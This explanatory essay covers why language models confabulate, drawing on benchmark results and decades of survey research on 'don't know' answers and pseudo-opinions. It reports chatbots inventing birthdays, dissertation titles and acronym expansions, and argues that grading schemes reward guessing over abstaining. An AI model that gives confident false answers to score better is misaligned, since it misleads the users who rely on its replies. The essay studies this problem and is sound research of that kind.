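# Teaching language models to say "I don't know" when their training text rarely does

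## What abstention is and how a language model is trained

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people often ask them factual questions. When the model lacks the fact needed to answer, it may still give a fluent, specific answer that is false, even though "I don't know" would have served the user better.

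In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts in May 2025 it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT placed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005 and Meta's Llama at MIT in 2007. All three gave plausible but incorrect titles, and the wrong year (the dissertation dates from 2001). Newer models made similar errors in November 2025, when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian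 Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

These answers are wrong, but they always have the right form. A model asked for a birthday gives a date, and one asked for a dissertation gives a title, a university and a year. The way models learn partly explains this pattern.

### From a corpus to a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining on a corpus, a very large body of text. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a word or a fragment of one). Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage:

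p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The training program then computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually comes next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss slightly, and then moves on to more text.

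Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. After the words "was born on", nearly every text continues with a date. A model can learn this without learning particular people's birthdays, and it will then spread most of its probability across dates and put very little on an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to some errors even if the corpus contained none.

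To produce text, the model draws a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. The same question probably produced three different birthdays because the probability was spread thinly over many dates, so each attempt drew a different one. A user who sees only one reply cannot tell whether the model would give the same date every time.

A pretrained model continues text, and turning it into an assistant takes further training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists the stages in their usual order. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good example answers and train the model on them much as it was trained on the corpus. The model learns from these examples how an assistant replies, including whether an assistant ever says "I don't know". The second stage is training on human feedback, in which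 people judge which of two answers is better. Many recent models are then trained with verifiable rewards, on tasks where a program can check the answer, for instance against the known result of a maths problem.

The later stages often use reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same question, a scorer gives each one a number, and an update makes the better-scored answers likelier. Suppose two answers out of eight earn 1 point and six earn 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the update weights each answer by its distance from the average, making the two good answers likelier with a weight of 0.75 and the other six less likely with a weight of 0.25. Over many thousands of questions, the model shifts towards the kinds of answers that score well. The scorer may be a second model trained to predict human preferences, or a simple check for correctness.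 Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading methods reward guessing over abstaining. The method can also only strengthen answers that the model already produces occasionally. If none of the eight answers is "I don't know", the scorer cannot reward that response.

### Declining, confabulating and being calibrated

Abstention means declining to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes partial cases, such as a reply that disclaims knowledge and then guesses. Kirichenko and colleagues also count replies that express uncertainty or add caveats. These choices affect measured abstention rates. In Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark, another language model judges whether a reply is an abstention. It agreed with human labels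 88% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

A confabulation is a fluent, specific but false answer that a model gives when it lacks the relevant knowledge. ("Knowledge" here is shorthand for reliably producing the right answer when asked.) Most of the literature uses the wider term "hallucination", which also covers other failures. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", its answers across ten trials were 2 and 3. The correct count is 1, and the letters were in the question, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, answers that change between attempts, as the birthdays did, are a common sign of confabulation. The sign is useful but not conclusive, since a model can also repeat the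 same false answer every time.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A language model's confidence may be a probability computed inside the model or a figure it states in words. Pretraining tends to calibrate the computed probabilities well, because the loss penalizes probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Later training stages can undo this. A chart from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

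Calibration alone does not make a model abstain. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe two extreme cases. A model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, while one that answers every question correctly but also reports 0% confidence is as badly calibrated as possible. Abstention still requires a rule that turns confidence into a decision, such as declining to answer whenever the chance of being right is below one half.

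### Two models and 100 questions

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With R right answers, W wrong ones and A abstentions,

coverage = (R + W) / (R + W + A)  and  risk = W / (R + W).

Accuracy and error rate, the more familiar measures, instead divide R and W respectively by the total number of questions. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The cautious model is gpt-5-thinking-mini, and the bold one is the older o4-mini.

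| Out of 100 questions | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Risk | 54% | 76% |

The bold model has higher accuracy, 24 to 22, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The cautious model has a lower error rate, but a program that replies "I don't know" to everything would have an even lower one.

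The models' ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the cautious model scores 22 − 26L and the bold one 24 − 75L. The bold model leads only while L is below 2/49, or about 0.04, so a user would have to accept about 25 extra wrong answers for each extra right one. Once L passes 22/26, or about 0.85, even the cautious model does worse than the program that always declines. L may be close to zero for a pub quiz, but it is far above 1 for the dose of a medicine.

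A cautious model can over-abstain, which means declining questions it could have answered correctly. The table does not show how many of the 52 declined questions were of that kind, but a second run of the comparison by Kalai and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. When told to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and declined only 1.5%. Guessing therefore added about 6 right answers per 100 questions, some of which must have been luck, and about 56 wrong ones, so the model was mostly right to decline. The usual over-abstention score, listed by Wen and colleagues, would not show this because it counts every declined question that has an answer, whether or not the model could have supplied it. By that measure, nearly two thirds of the test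 would count as over-abstention.

Models have become much better since then, but the most accurate ones are still not always the best at abstaining when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on it, at 79%, while two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate differs from risk because it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. The models in the table would score 33% and 99%. A model that always abstained would score 0%, so a low rate is little evidence of how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

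The benchmark also has a net score, which gives 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. When the first version came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a version from which Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that had become too easy. A model can also confabulate less without giving fewer right answers. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy.

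### Other reasons to decline

A model may also have good reason to decline when no fact is missing from its training. Some questions have no answer that anyone could give. Others leave out something essential: Kirichenko and colleagues use the example of a dog owner who asks how much Prednisone to give, at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of asking whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. A good reply to such a question may decline, or may point out the mistake and answer a corrected question. Finally, an answer may be harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the model should then withhold it even though it may well know it.

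Wen and colleagues put the difference into symbols. For a question x and a possible answer y, they define a(x) as the degree to which the question can be answered at all, h(x) and h(x, y) as how well the question and the answer fit human values, and c(x, y) as the model's confidence in its answer. The system should decline if any of these is zero. The function a depends only on the question, so a careful reader can often spot problems like the winged leopards or the missing weight without knowing anything about the model. Confidence also depends on the model. Kalai's family could answer "When was Adam Kalai born?", but whether a model should decline it depends on what that model has learned, so two models may rightly treat it differently.

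Models that are good at declining one kind of question are not reliably good at declining others. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, on more than 35,000 questions. The models scored close to perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that lack necessary details. Only one of the benchmark's six situations, questions about events after the training data ends, is close to the birthday case. Much of the research on abstention also focuses on questions that can't be answered as asked, as *I-CALM* (2026) notes before turning to questions with a checkable answer that the model may not know. A high score for spotting defective questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will admit to a gap in its own knowledge, and the training text helps least with such gaps.

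People don't know the answers to most questions they could be asked, but they seldom write that down, so their writing reveals far less ignorance than they had. How can a model trained on such text learn to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know a fact, and still answer when it does?

One proposal is to add training text and examples in which somebody admits to not knowing. Another is to change the objective, the score that training pushes up, so that declining scores higher than giving an answer that is probably wrong. A third is to leave the decision to abstain to a separate selector, which checks each of the model's answers and either shows it or holds it back.

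## What survey research found about "don't know" answers

Survey researchers met a version of this problem long before language models existed. When an interviewer asks people about a bill they have never heard of, many give an opinion anyway. Questionnaire writers can make it easier or harder to admit ignorance. In a split-sample experiment, a random half of the respondents sees a question with an explicit don't-know option ("don't know" or "no opinion"), and the other half sees the same question without it. Because the split is random, any difference between the halves' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the option.

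### Opinions on obscure and invented laws

In experiments published in 1980, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about two real but very obscure pieces of legislation, one on agricultural trade and one on monetary control, and 25% to 30% said they were for or against. When the question explicitly offered "don't know" as an answer, 10% or less gave an opinion. Schuman and Presser also concluded that an old pollsters' story, in which 70% of the public gave an opinion on an invented "Metallic Metals Act", was apocryphal.

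A few of those respondents might have known about the bills. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati ruled this out by asking about a made-up "Public Affairs Act", and in 1980 they reported much the same pattern. About a third of respondents gave an opinion on the act, but only about one in ten did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Researchers call an opinion on something the respondent knows nothing about a "pseudo-opinion". It is the closest thing in survey research to a language model's confabulation.

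Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran a further experiment and a replication with three invented issues, and attributed much of people's tendency to give pseudo-opinions to pressure. Some of the pressure comes from the wording of the question, since "Do you favour or oppose the act?" implies that the act exists and that the respondent has a view on it. The rest comes from the way the interviewer handles a "don't know". Bishop and colleagues also tested whether pseudo-opinions come from people who generally dislike admitting ignorance, using one item from a standard questionnaire on the wish to look good, and found little or no relationship. One item is weak evidence, but another result also suggests that the situation matters more than the person. Black respondents and less educated respondents gave more pseudo-opinions than others when the question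 had no filter, but these differences disappeared when the interviewer first asked whether people had an opinion.

Researchers at the University of Surrey repeated the experiment in Britain in August 2006, in a face-to-face survey by the polling company Ipsos MORI. Interviewers told half the respondents that Parliament was considering a Monetary Control Bill and the other half that it was considering an Agricultural Trade Bill. Neither bill existed. The answer options ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle. Interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an option, but recorded it if a respondent volunteered it. The share of respondents who took a side was 15% for the monetary bill and 11% for the trade bill.

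These figures are much lower than the American ones, but the American questions, unlike the British ones, had no middle answer. Between a fifth and a quarter of the British respondents chose the middle answer, and the researchers suspected that many did so to avoid both taking sides and admitting ignorance. Including everyone who chose it brings both totals to a little over a third. After the question, the interviewers told everyone who had admitted not knowing the bill that it was fictitious. They said nothing to those who had given an opinion, to spare them embarrassment.

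The British results also suggest that some people form a pseudo-opinion by guessing what the question is about. Labour voters were significantly more likely than others to support the trade bill, and the researchers think they took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news at the time. The political scientist Philip Converse had suggested in 1964 that many respondents in effect flip a mental coin. A biased coin could explain why supporters of the monetary bill outnumbered opponents by two to one, but it less easily explains the difference between Labour voters and others. Schuman and Presser had already described their respondents as making "an educated (though wrong) guess" about what the bills were, and then answering sensibly about what they had imagined. The chatbots that had to expand "PGGB" similarly made up names that fitted the letters.

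People who knew more about politics were less likely to give a pseudo-opinion, although the effect was statistically clear only for the trade bill, and the researchers measured knowledge with just three quiz questions. Interest in politics had the opposite effect, with each step up in self-declared interest raising the odds of an opinion on the trade bill by about 150%. This effect was stronger when the interviewer asked about interest first, presumably because people who have just claimed to follow politics find it awkward to admit they have never heard of a bill. People who considered themselves confident also gave more opinions on the monetary bill, though not on the trade bill. So the people most inclined to invent an opinion seem to be those who feel they ought to have one, and they are not necessarily the least informed.

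### Satisficing

In 1991 Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies surveys, gave a reason to doubt that a don't-know option is as clear an improvement as the experiments with invented laws suggest. In his theory, to answer accurately, respondents have to understand the question, search their memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgement, and choose the listed answer that fits best. This is tiring, particularly in a long interview in which they have nothing to gain, and many people put in less effort than it requires.

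Krosnick called this satisficing, a word he took from the economist Herbert Simon. In its weak form, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly, for instance by taking the first answer that seems reasonable. In its strong form, the respondent skips the memory search and the judgement and picks an answer that will seem acceptable. That answer could be the status quo, the same rating for every item, a random choice or "don't know". Satisficing should be more common when the question is hard, when the respondent finds this kind of thinking difficult, and when motivation is low.

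A respondent asked whether Congress should cut the tax on capital gains might, after half a minute, remember who pays the tax, connect this with her views on inequality, and decide that she is against a cut. If the questionnaire offers "don't know", she can tick that after five seconds instead, and the survey won't record an opinion that she had or could have formed.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about surveys that omit the "don't know" option. If the option attracts only people with nothing to report, then leaving it out should fill the data with made-up answers. If it mainly attracts people who are saving effort, leaving it out should recover real opinions without making the data worse.

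Krosnick and twelve colleagues tested the satisficing explanation in 2002, using nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990. "No opinion" answers were most common among the least educated respondents, among people who answered in secret instead of aloud, among people who had put little effort into their answers, and on questions late in the survey. Some of these results are weaker evidence for satisficing than others. Less educated people may choose "no opinion" more often because they know less about the issue, and people may admit ignorance more freely when no interviewer is listening, as Bishop's pressure account would predict. The effect of question position is harder to explain in these ways, because people are more tired by the end of an interview but don't know less.

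The same article reports two tests of data quality. In the first, the researchers measured consistency over time, since more people should change their answers when asked again later if leaving out the "don't know" option forces them to make answers up. In the second, they altered something in the question that ought to shift a considered opinion and checked whether the answers shifted. Leaving out the option did not make the answers worse on either test. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option may not improve the data and may prevent surveys from recording some meaningful opinions.

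The British experiment points to a weakness in the consistency test. People who judge an unfamiliar bill by its name and their party loyalty may well give the same answer a few months later, because neither has changed. Stable answers therefore needn't come from knowledge of the issue.

Even so, the article was very influential. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reports that it became conventional wisdom that a don't-know option mainly invites people to satisfice, and that many survey organizations don't offer one. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, instead lets people who fill in the questionnaire themselves skip attitude questions they don't want to answer.

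### Online surveys

Letting people skip questions is a poor substitute for offering a "don't know" option. In late 2022, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 American adults from an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies, on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and taxes. Everyone could skip questions, but only half saw a "don't know" option. Of the 19,240 questions put to each half, those without the option skipped 10 (0.05%), while those with it skipped or chose "don't know" on 2,868 (15%). It is far more plausible that people without the option answered whether or not they had an opinion than that nearly all of them had one on all eight policies.

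Van de Maat's *Public opinion without opinions* (2019) had already found a similar jump in the Netherlands. In February 2012, 5,728 members of a Dutch internet panel answered 14 opinion questions in one of four versions.

| How the questionnaire treated "don't know" | Questions without an opinion | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| In the question and in the list of answers | 16% | 196 seconds |
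| In the list of answers only | 14% | 186 seconds |
| Not listed, but skipping allowed | 1% | 183 seconds |
| Not listed, and an answer compulsory | 0% | 181 seconds |

When asked whether the United Nations has too little power, 39% of people gave no opinion in the version that offered this option most explicitly, compared with 4% in the version that only let them skip the question. The introduction to the second version said that people could skip questions, but panel members were not used to having that choice, and van de Maat suggests that some missed this. Most of the effect came from including a no-opinion option in the list of answers. Mentioning it in the question as well made little difference.

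Van de Maat also used the times to test the theory of satisficing. If people chose "don't know" to save effort, they should have finished sooner when the option was visible, but they took slightly longer. This evidence is limited because only the most explicit version differed significantly from the others, and its questions contained extra words about not knowing, which take time to read. A few people may also have rushed without lowering the average, if a larger number stopped to consider whether they had an opinion. Still, the times suggest that people in this panel did not use the option mainly to save effort.

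How often people choose "don't know" depends heavily on the subject. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, 6% to 13% of people chose it on most policies, 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax, a federal tax on large inheritances. A majority wanted to abolish the estate tax when the survey didn't offer "don't know", but "don't know" was the most common answer when it did. Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three questions with the versions swapped, so that people who had seen "don't know" the first time no longer did. One of these people complained about the estate tax question, writing that "I did not change from not knowing to knowing" within a few pages and that the researchers should treat the second answer as forced and invalid.

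A don't-know option also had a larger effect on people who knew less about politics. It raised the share of non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right, and by about 10 points among those who got four or five right. Both accounts predict this difference, because people who know less have more ignorance to admit and also find the questions harder, which gives them more reason to avoid the work of answering.

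To separate the accounts, Elkjær and Wlezien asked everyone who gave an opinion how sure they were of it. Those who had been offered a "don't know" option were surer on average, by 0.2 standard deviations across all eight policies and by 0.6 on the estate tax. They argue that satisficing gives no reason to expect this difference. The result shows that unsure people choose "don't know" when they can, but not that they have no opinion, since they may have a weak one. People also expressed high confidence on every question, and 79% of those who answered on the estate tax said they felt fairly or extremely sure. Since 38.5% would have chosen "don't know" if offered it, some of the people who weren't offered it must have claimed to be sure of an answer they would otherwise not have given.

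Matthew Graham's *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) found the same link between "don't know" and uncertainty on a larger scale, using 161 questions from 11 surveys between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half of the variation in the average confidence of those who answered it. When many people say they don't know, those who do answer are probably less sure too. A survey that leaves out the option loses both the "don't know" answers and this evidence about everyone else's confidence.

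When people can say "don't know", they tend to give fewer lukewarm answers. Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) describes split-sample tests in the United States and Australia. Without the option, 34% of Americans had "some confidence" in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and 42% had "not too much". When people could answer that they had never heard of him, those shares fell by 14 and 17 points, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all stayed about the same. In Australia, "average" ratings fell from 47% to 33% for Chinese universities and from 40% to 27% for Chinese entertainment. Without a "don't know" option, some people had apparently chosen a middle answer instead, much as they had for the invented British bills. Pew Research Center was inclined to offer the option in future online surveys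 for its international research.

### Knowledge questions

Researchers can't tell from an opinion survey whether people who say "don't know" actually have an opinion, because nobody can look up a person's true opinion. With a factual question, such as who the finance minister is, a researcher can accept a "don't know", then press for an answer and check whether it is right. Factual questions are also much closer to what people ask a language model.

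The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued in a series of articles, some with colleagues, that "don't know" answers hide partial knowledge. For example, two people might take a test of 12 questions with four possible answers each, and both might be able to rule out only one wrong answer on every question. A guess among the other three has a one in three chance of being right, so if one person guesses every time and the other always says "don't know", the guesser can expect 4 right answers while the other gets none. The test would rank the guesser as better informed, although the two differ only in their willingness to guess.

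This matters most in comparisons between groups, such as tests of political knowledge, where men regularly score higher than women. As *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* explains, the usual practice counts "don't know" together with wrong answers, and Mondak and Belinda Davis suggested in 2001 that this may distort the measured gap. If women are less willing to guess, they will score lower than men who know just as much. Mondak proposed leaving out the "don't know" option, as educational tests do, so that everybody guesses. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize reward guessing in the same way, because they count only right answers.

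Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Patten Smith tested the argument directly in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007). They let people answer "don't know" and then asked those who did for their best guess. If Mondak were right, these guesses should have beaten chance. In the example above, a person who can rule out one of the four answers would be right 33% of the time, against 25% for someone guessing blindly. The guesses in the experiment were statistically no better than chance. The experiment could have missed a small advantage, but it found little sign of the hidden knowledge that Mondak's remedy is meant to bring out.

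Robert Luskin and John Bullock came to a similar conclusion in 2011 by varying the instructions. They discouraged "don't know" for some respondents by leaving it out and probing for an answer, encouraged it for others by telling them to say so when unsure, and treated a third group neutrally. They found no evidence that people were hiding knowledge behind the response. Researchers had worried about this partly because the wording affects how much the public appears to know. *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), a blog post, points out that encouraging the response can produce a more disappointing picture. If the people who say "don't know" really don't know, that picture is also more accurate. Luskin and colleagues reviewed 180 media polls in 2018 and found that fewer than 9% offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure".

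Drawing on several of these experiments, *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, the supplement to a statistical model of survey guessing, estimates that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still say "don't know". Suppose that 500 people out of 1,000 know the answer to a question and that 300 of the other 500 say "don't know". About 15 of the people who know the answer would say it too, so roughly one "don't know" in 20 would hide the right answer. In their review of the dispute, Elkjær and Wlezien note a later analysis in which differences in the five main personality traits did not affect what the response meant.

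Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. They got the same result on an academic election survey and Google Surveys, but on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, people did conceal knowledge behind "don't know". Brown and Pope attribute this to workers' experience with attention checks and other quality controls, from which they learn to avoid mistakes. The experiment didn't vary that experience, so the explanation is an inference, though a plausible one. It suggests that "don't know" can become less honest when people have learned to fear errors more than they value right answers.

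Pressure to answer factual questions also exaggerates how much people disagree, which a count of right and wrong answers doesn't show. Republicans and Democrats often give different answers to questions of fact, which can look as though they hold different beliefs. John Bullock, who has reviewed this research, told Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research in *How does partisanship shape voters perception of the facts* that with even slight encouragement to say "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses". Much of the apparent disagreement, then, comes from people who don't know the fact and answer according to their party loyalties, as British voters did with the trade bill.

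### Invented answers and withheld ones

Some people invent answers when a survey has no "don't know" option, but offering one leads some people who have an answer to stop trying to find it. Elkjær and Wlezien estimated the size of both effects in their own data by looking at the people who would have said "don't know" if they had seen the option. They estimated that 37% of this group answered at random without it, while the other 63% had a preference they would not have reported if they had seen the option. The share who answered at random ranged from 73% among the least politically informed to 4% among the best informed.

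The estimate assumes that people who say "don't know" to save effort hold the same views, on average, as those who answer. Let p be the share in favour of a policy among people who give an opinion when the option is there, d the share who choose "don't know", and r the fraction of those who would otherwise answer at random. Without the option, the share in favour would then be

p − d × r × (p − 0.5).

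With 70% in favour, 15% choosing "don't know" and r at 37%, support would still be about 69%, because random answers split evenly between the two sides and largely cancel out. This helps to explain why van de Maat, and also Elkjær and Wlezien, found that offering a "don't know" option hardly changed the balance of views among people who gave an opinion. Their results don't show that few answers were made up, since even a fair number of random answers barely moves the total.

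The assumption doesn't always fit. On the estate tax, 56% of the least informed chose "don't know" when they could, and 39% of those who answered wanted to keep the tax. Without the option, almost half of the least informed wanted to keep it, a rise of 10 points. By the formula, the rise could have been only about 6 points, even if all the would-be "don't knows" had answered at random. The difference may be due to chance, since only about 190 poorly informed people gave an opinion when "don't know" was offered. Or the would-be "don't knows" may have leaned towards keeping the tax for some reason of their own, as people did with the invented bills. Either way, the figures of 37% and 73% are rough.

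The experiments on facts found much less withholding than the experiments on opinions. One likely reason is that a few more seconds of effort seldom help someone recall a minister's name, whereas a view on capital gains tax has to be put together from several things the person knows, so saying "don't know" saves real effort. If so, letting people or models say "don't know" loses few correct answers on short factual questions, which are also the ones where a model's confabulations are easiest to recognize. It could lose considerably more on questions that need several steps of reasoning, where the person or model might have reached the answer by carrying on.

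## Why written text records less ignorance than people have

In the survey experiments, researchers knew whom they had asked, so they could count the people who gave no answer. They can't do this with a corpus, because a web page about a food mixer contains only the words of people who chose to write about it, with no trace of the many others who read it and had nothing to add. A corpus is therefore a little like the results of an enormous survey that most people never answered. This comparison is an argument, not an established result, and the evidence for it is scattered across studies that mostly had other purposes.

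### Three kinds of missing data

When a survey is incomplete, statisticians first ask why the answers are missing. They usually sort the reasons into three kinds, which go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) applies these three kinds to machine learning.

Data are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to the people or their answers. If a server fault deletes every fiftieth reply on a forum, the remaining replies should contain about the same proportion of "I don't know" as before.

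Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on things the researcher has recorded. Suppose a forum polls 500 newcomers and 500 regulars on whether they know a fact. Of the newcomers, 80% don't know it, and 10% of them reply to the poll whether or not they know it. Of the regulars, 40% don't know it, and half reply, again whether or not they know it. The forum receives 50 replies from newcomers, 40 of them "don't know", and 250 from regulars, 100 of them "don't know". So 47% of all replies are "don't know", although 60% of the people polled don't know the fact. The forum can correct this because it knows who is a newcomer. It calculates the rate for each group, 80% and 40%, and averages the two because the groups are the same size. The correction works as long as, within each group, knowing the fact doesn't affect whether someone replies.

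Data are missing not at random when the gaps depend on something that nobody recorded. That may be the missing answer itself, as when a forum reader says nothing because she doesn't know. Statisticians call this informative nonresponse. Robinson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a reviewer who can't decide whether an email is fraudulent returns no label for it. The program trained on the reviewer's labels then learns mostly from the easy emails.

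Robinson and colleagues distinguish two harmful effects of missing labels. The volume effect is that fewer examples are left to learn from, and the imbalance effect is that the mix of examples changes. So much text remains in a language model's corpus that the volume effect hardly matters, but the imbalance effect does, and collecting more text in the same way will not reduce it.

### A forum question with 1,000 readers

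Suppose 1,000 people read a question on a forum, and 100 of them know the answer. If 20% of those 100 post it, there are 20 answers. If 0.2% of the other 900 post that they don't know, there are 1.8 such posts on average. "I don't know" then makes up about 8% of the posts (1.8 of 21.8), though 90% of the readers don't know the answer.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds. If a is the share of knowledgeable readers who post and b is the share of ignorant readers who admit it, then

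odds of "don't know" among posts = odds of ignorance among readers × (b / a).

Here the odds of not knowing are 9 to 1 among readers and b/a is 0.2/20, or 1/100, so the odds among posts are 0.09 to 1. Somebody who knew b/a could use the posts to calculate the share of readers who don't know. A ratio of 1/100 gives 90%, but with the same posts a ratio of 1/10 gives only 47%.

The posts alone don't show whether 90% of a forum's readers are ignorant or 10% are. Suppose that in a second forum, 900 of the 1,000 readers know the answer, 2.2% of them post it, and 1.8% of the other 100 admit that they don't know. This forum also ends up with about 20 answers and 1.8 admissions. Silence from ignorance is the hardest kind of missing data to deal with because the recorded data look the same whether it is common or rare.

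The economist Charles Manski has argued that researchers in this position should report the full range of answers the data allow before adding any assumptions. In the example, 978.2 of the 1,000 readers are silent. The share of readers who don't know the answer is 0.18% (1.8 in 1,000) if all the silent readers know it, and 98% (980 in 1,000) if none of them do. Without information about the silent readers, the posts are compatible with any share in between.

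The example makes the forum look better than real ones in one respect, because it assumes that ignorant readers never guess. People in surveys give pseudo-opinions, and people on forums post wrong answers. If 1% of the ignorant readers posted a guess, there would be nine more answers, and the share of "don't know" would fall to about 6%. The upper limit would also rise from 98% to 100% unless somebody checked the answers, since any answer might be a guess.

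### From readers to training text

An admission of ignorance has to pass several filters to reach a model. Somebody has to write and choose to mention not knowing. An editor or a website has to keep the remark, and the people who build the corpus or dataset must not remove it. Each filter multiplies the odds again. If the forum kept 90% of answers but only half of the admissions, and the corpus builders then dropped half of the remaining admissions and none of the answers, the 8% in the example would shrink to about 2.4%. Those rates are invented, and the real ones are mostly unknown, but there is some evidence about each filter.

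Few people write much. *SE-PQA* (2023), a dataset from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, contains about 2.17 million answers and 589,000 users. The median user posted a single question or answer, and about 80% posted no more than two. Even if each of them had posted two answers, the remaining fifth would have written about 57% of the answers, more than ten each on average. These frequent writers presumably choose questions they think they can answer. People who only read the site don't appear in the dataset.

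People often choose not to write that they don't know something. Amazon's product pages suggest that more of them will write it when a website asks them directly, as a survey does. Amazon used to email shoppers' questions to customers who had bought or reviewed the product. A user in the forum thread *Why do people answer amazon product questions, "I don't know"?* was asked about replacement wheels for a cart and decided, "I don't know the answer, so I won't reply." Other customers did reply, and their "I don't know" or "I haven't opened it yet" appeared on the product page. This baffled shoppers until someone explained, as a user does in *Amazon wanting me to answer customers questions*, that these people had received an email and may not have realised their reply would be public.

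These anecdotes don't give a rate, but an experiment in a related setting does. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), crowd workers answered a search system's questions about a product and could click a "not sure" button. They were right 73.1% of the time, wrong 17.3% of the time, and chose "not sure" 9.6% of the time. Even with the option to admit doubt, they gave wrong answers nearly twice as often as they chose "not sure". They took longer to choose "not sure" than to give other answers, so they were probably not using it to save effort.

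Comparing speech with writing also suggests that text records less ignorance, though less clearly. *Lexical bundles in university spoken and written registers* (Biber and Barbieri, 2007) counts four-word "lexical bundles", sequences that occur at least 40 times per million words, and gives "I don't know what" as a typical one from conversation. *A corpus-driven approach to formulaic language in English* (Biber, 2009) gives "I don't know if" as another example. Of the university registers compared in the 2007 paper, textbooks and academic prose have by far the fewest bundles. But they use fewer recurring sequences of every sort, so this is weak evidence about "I don't know" in particular. Many spoken uses of the phrase also aren't admissions of ignorance. For example, someone who says "I don't know if you've seen it" is usually about to describe the thing.

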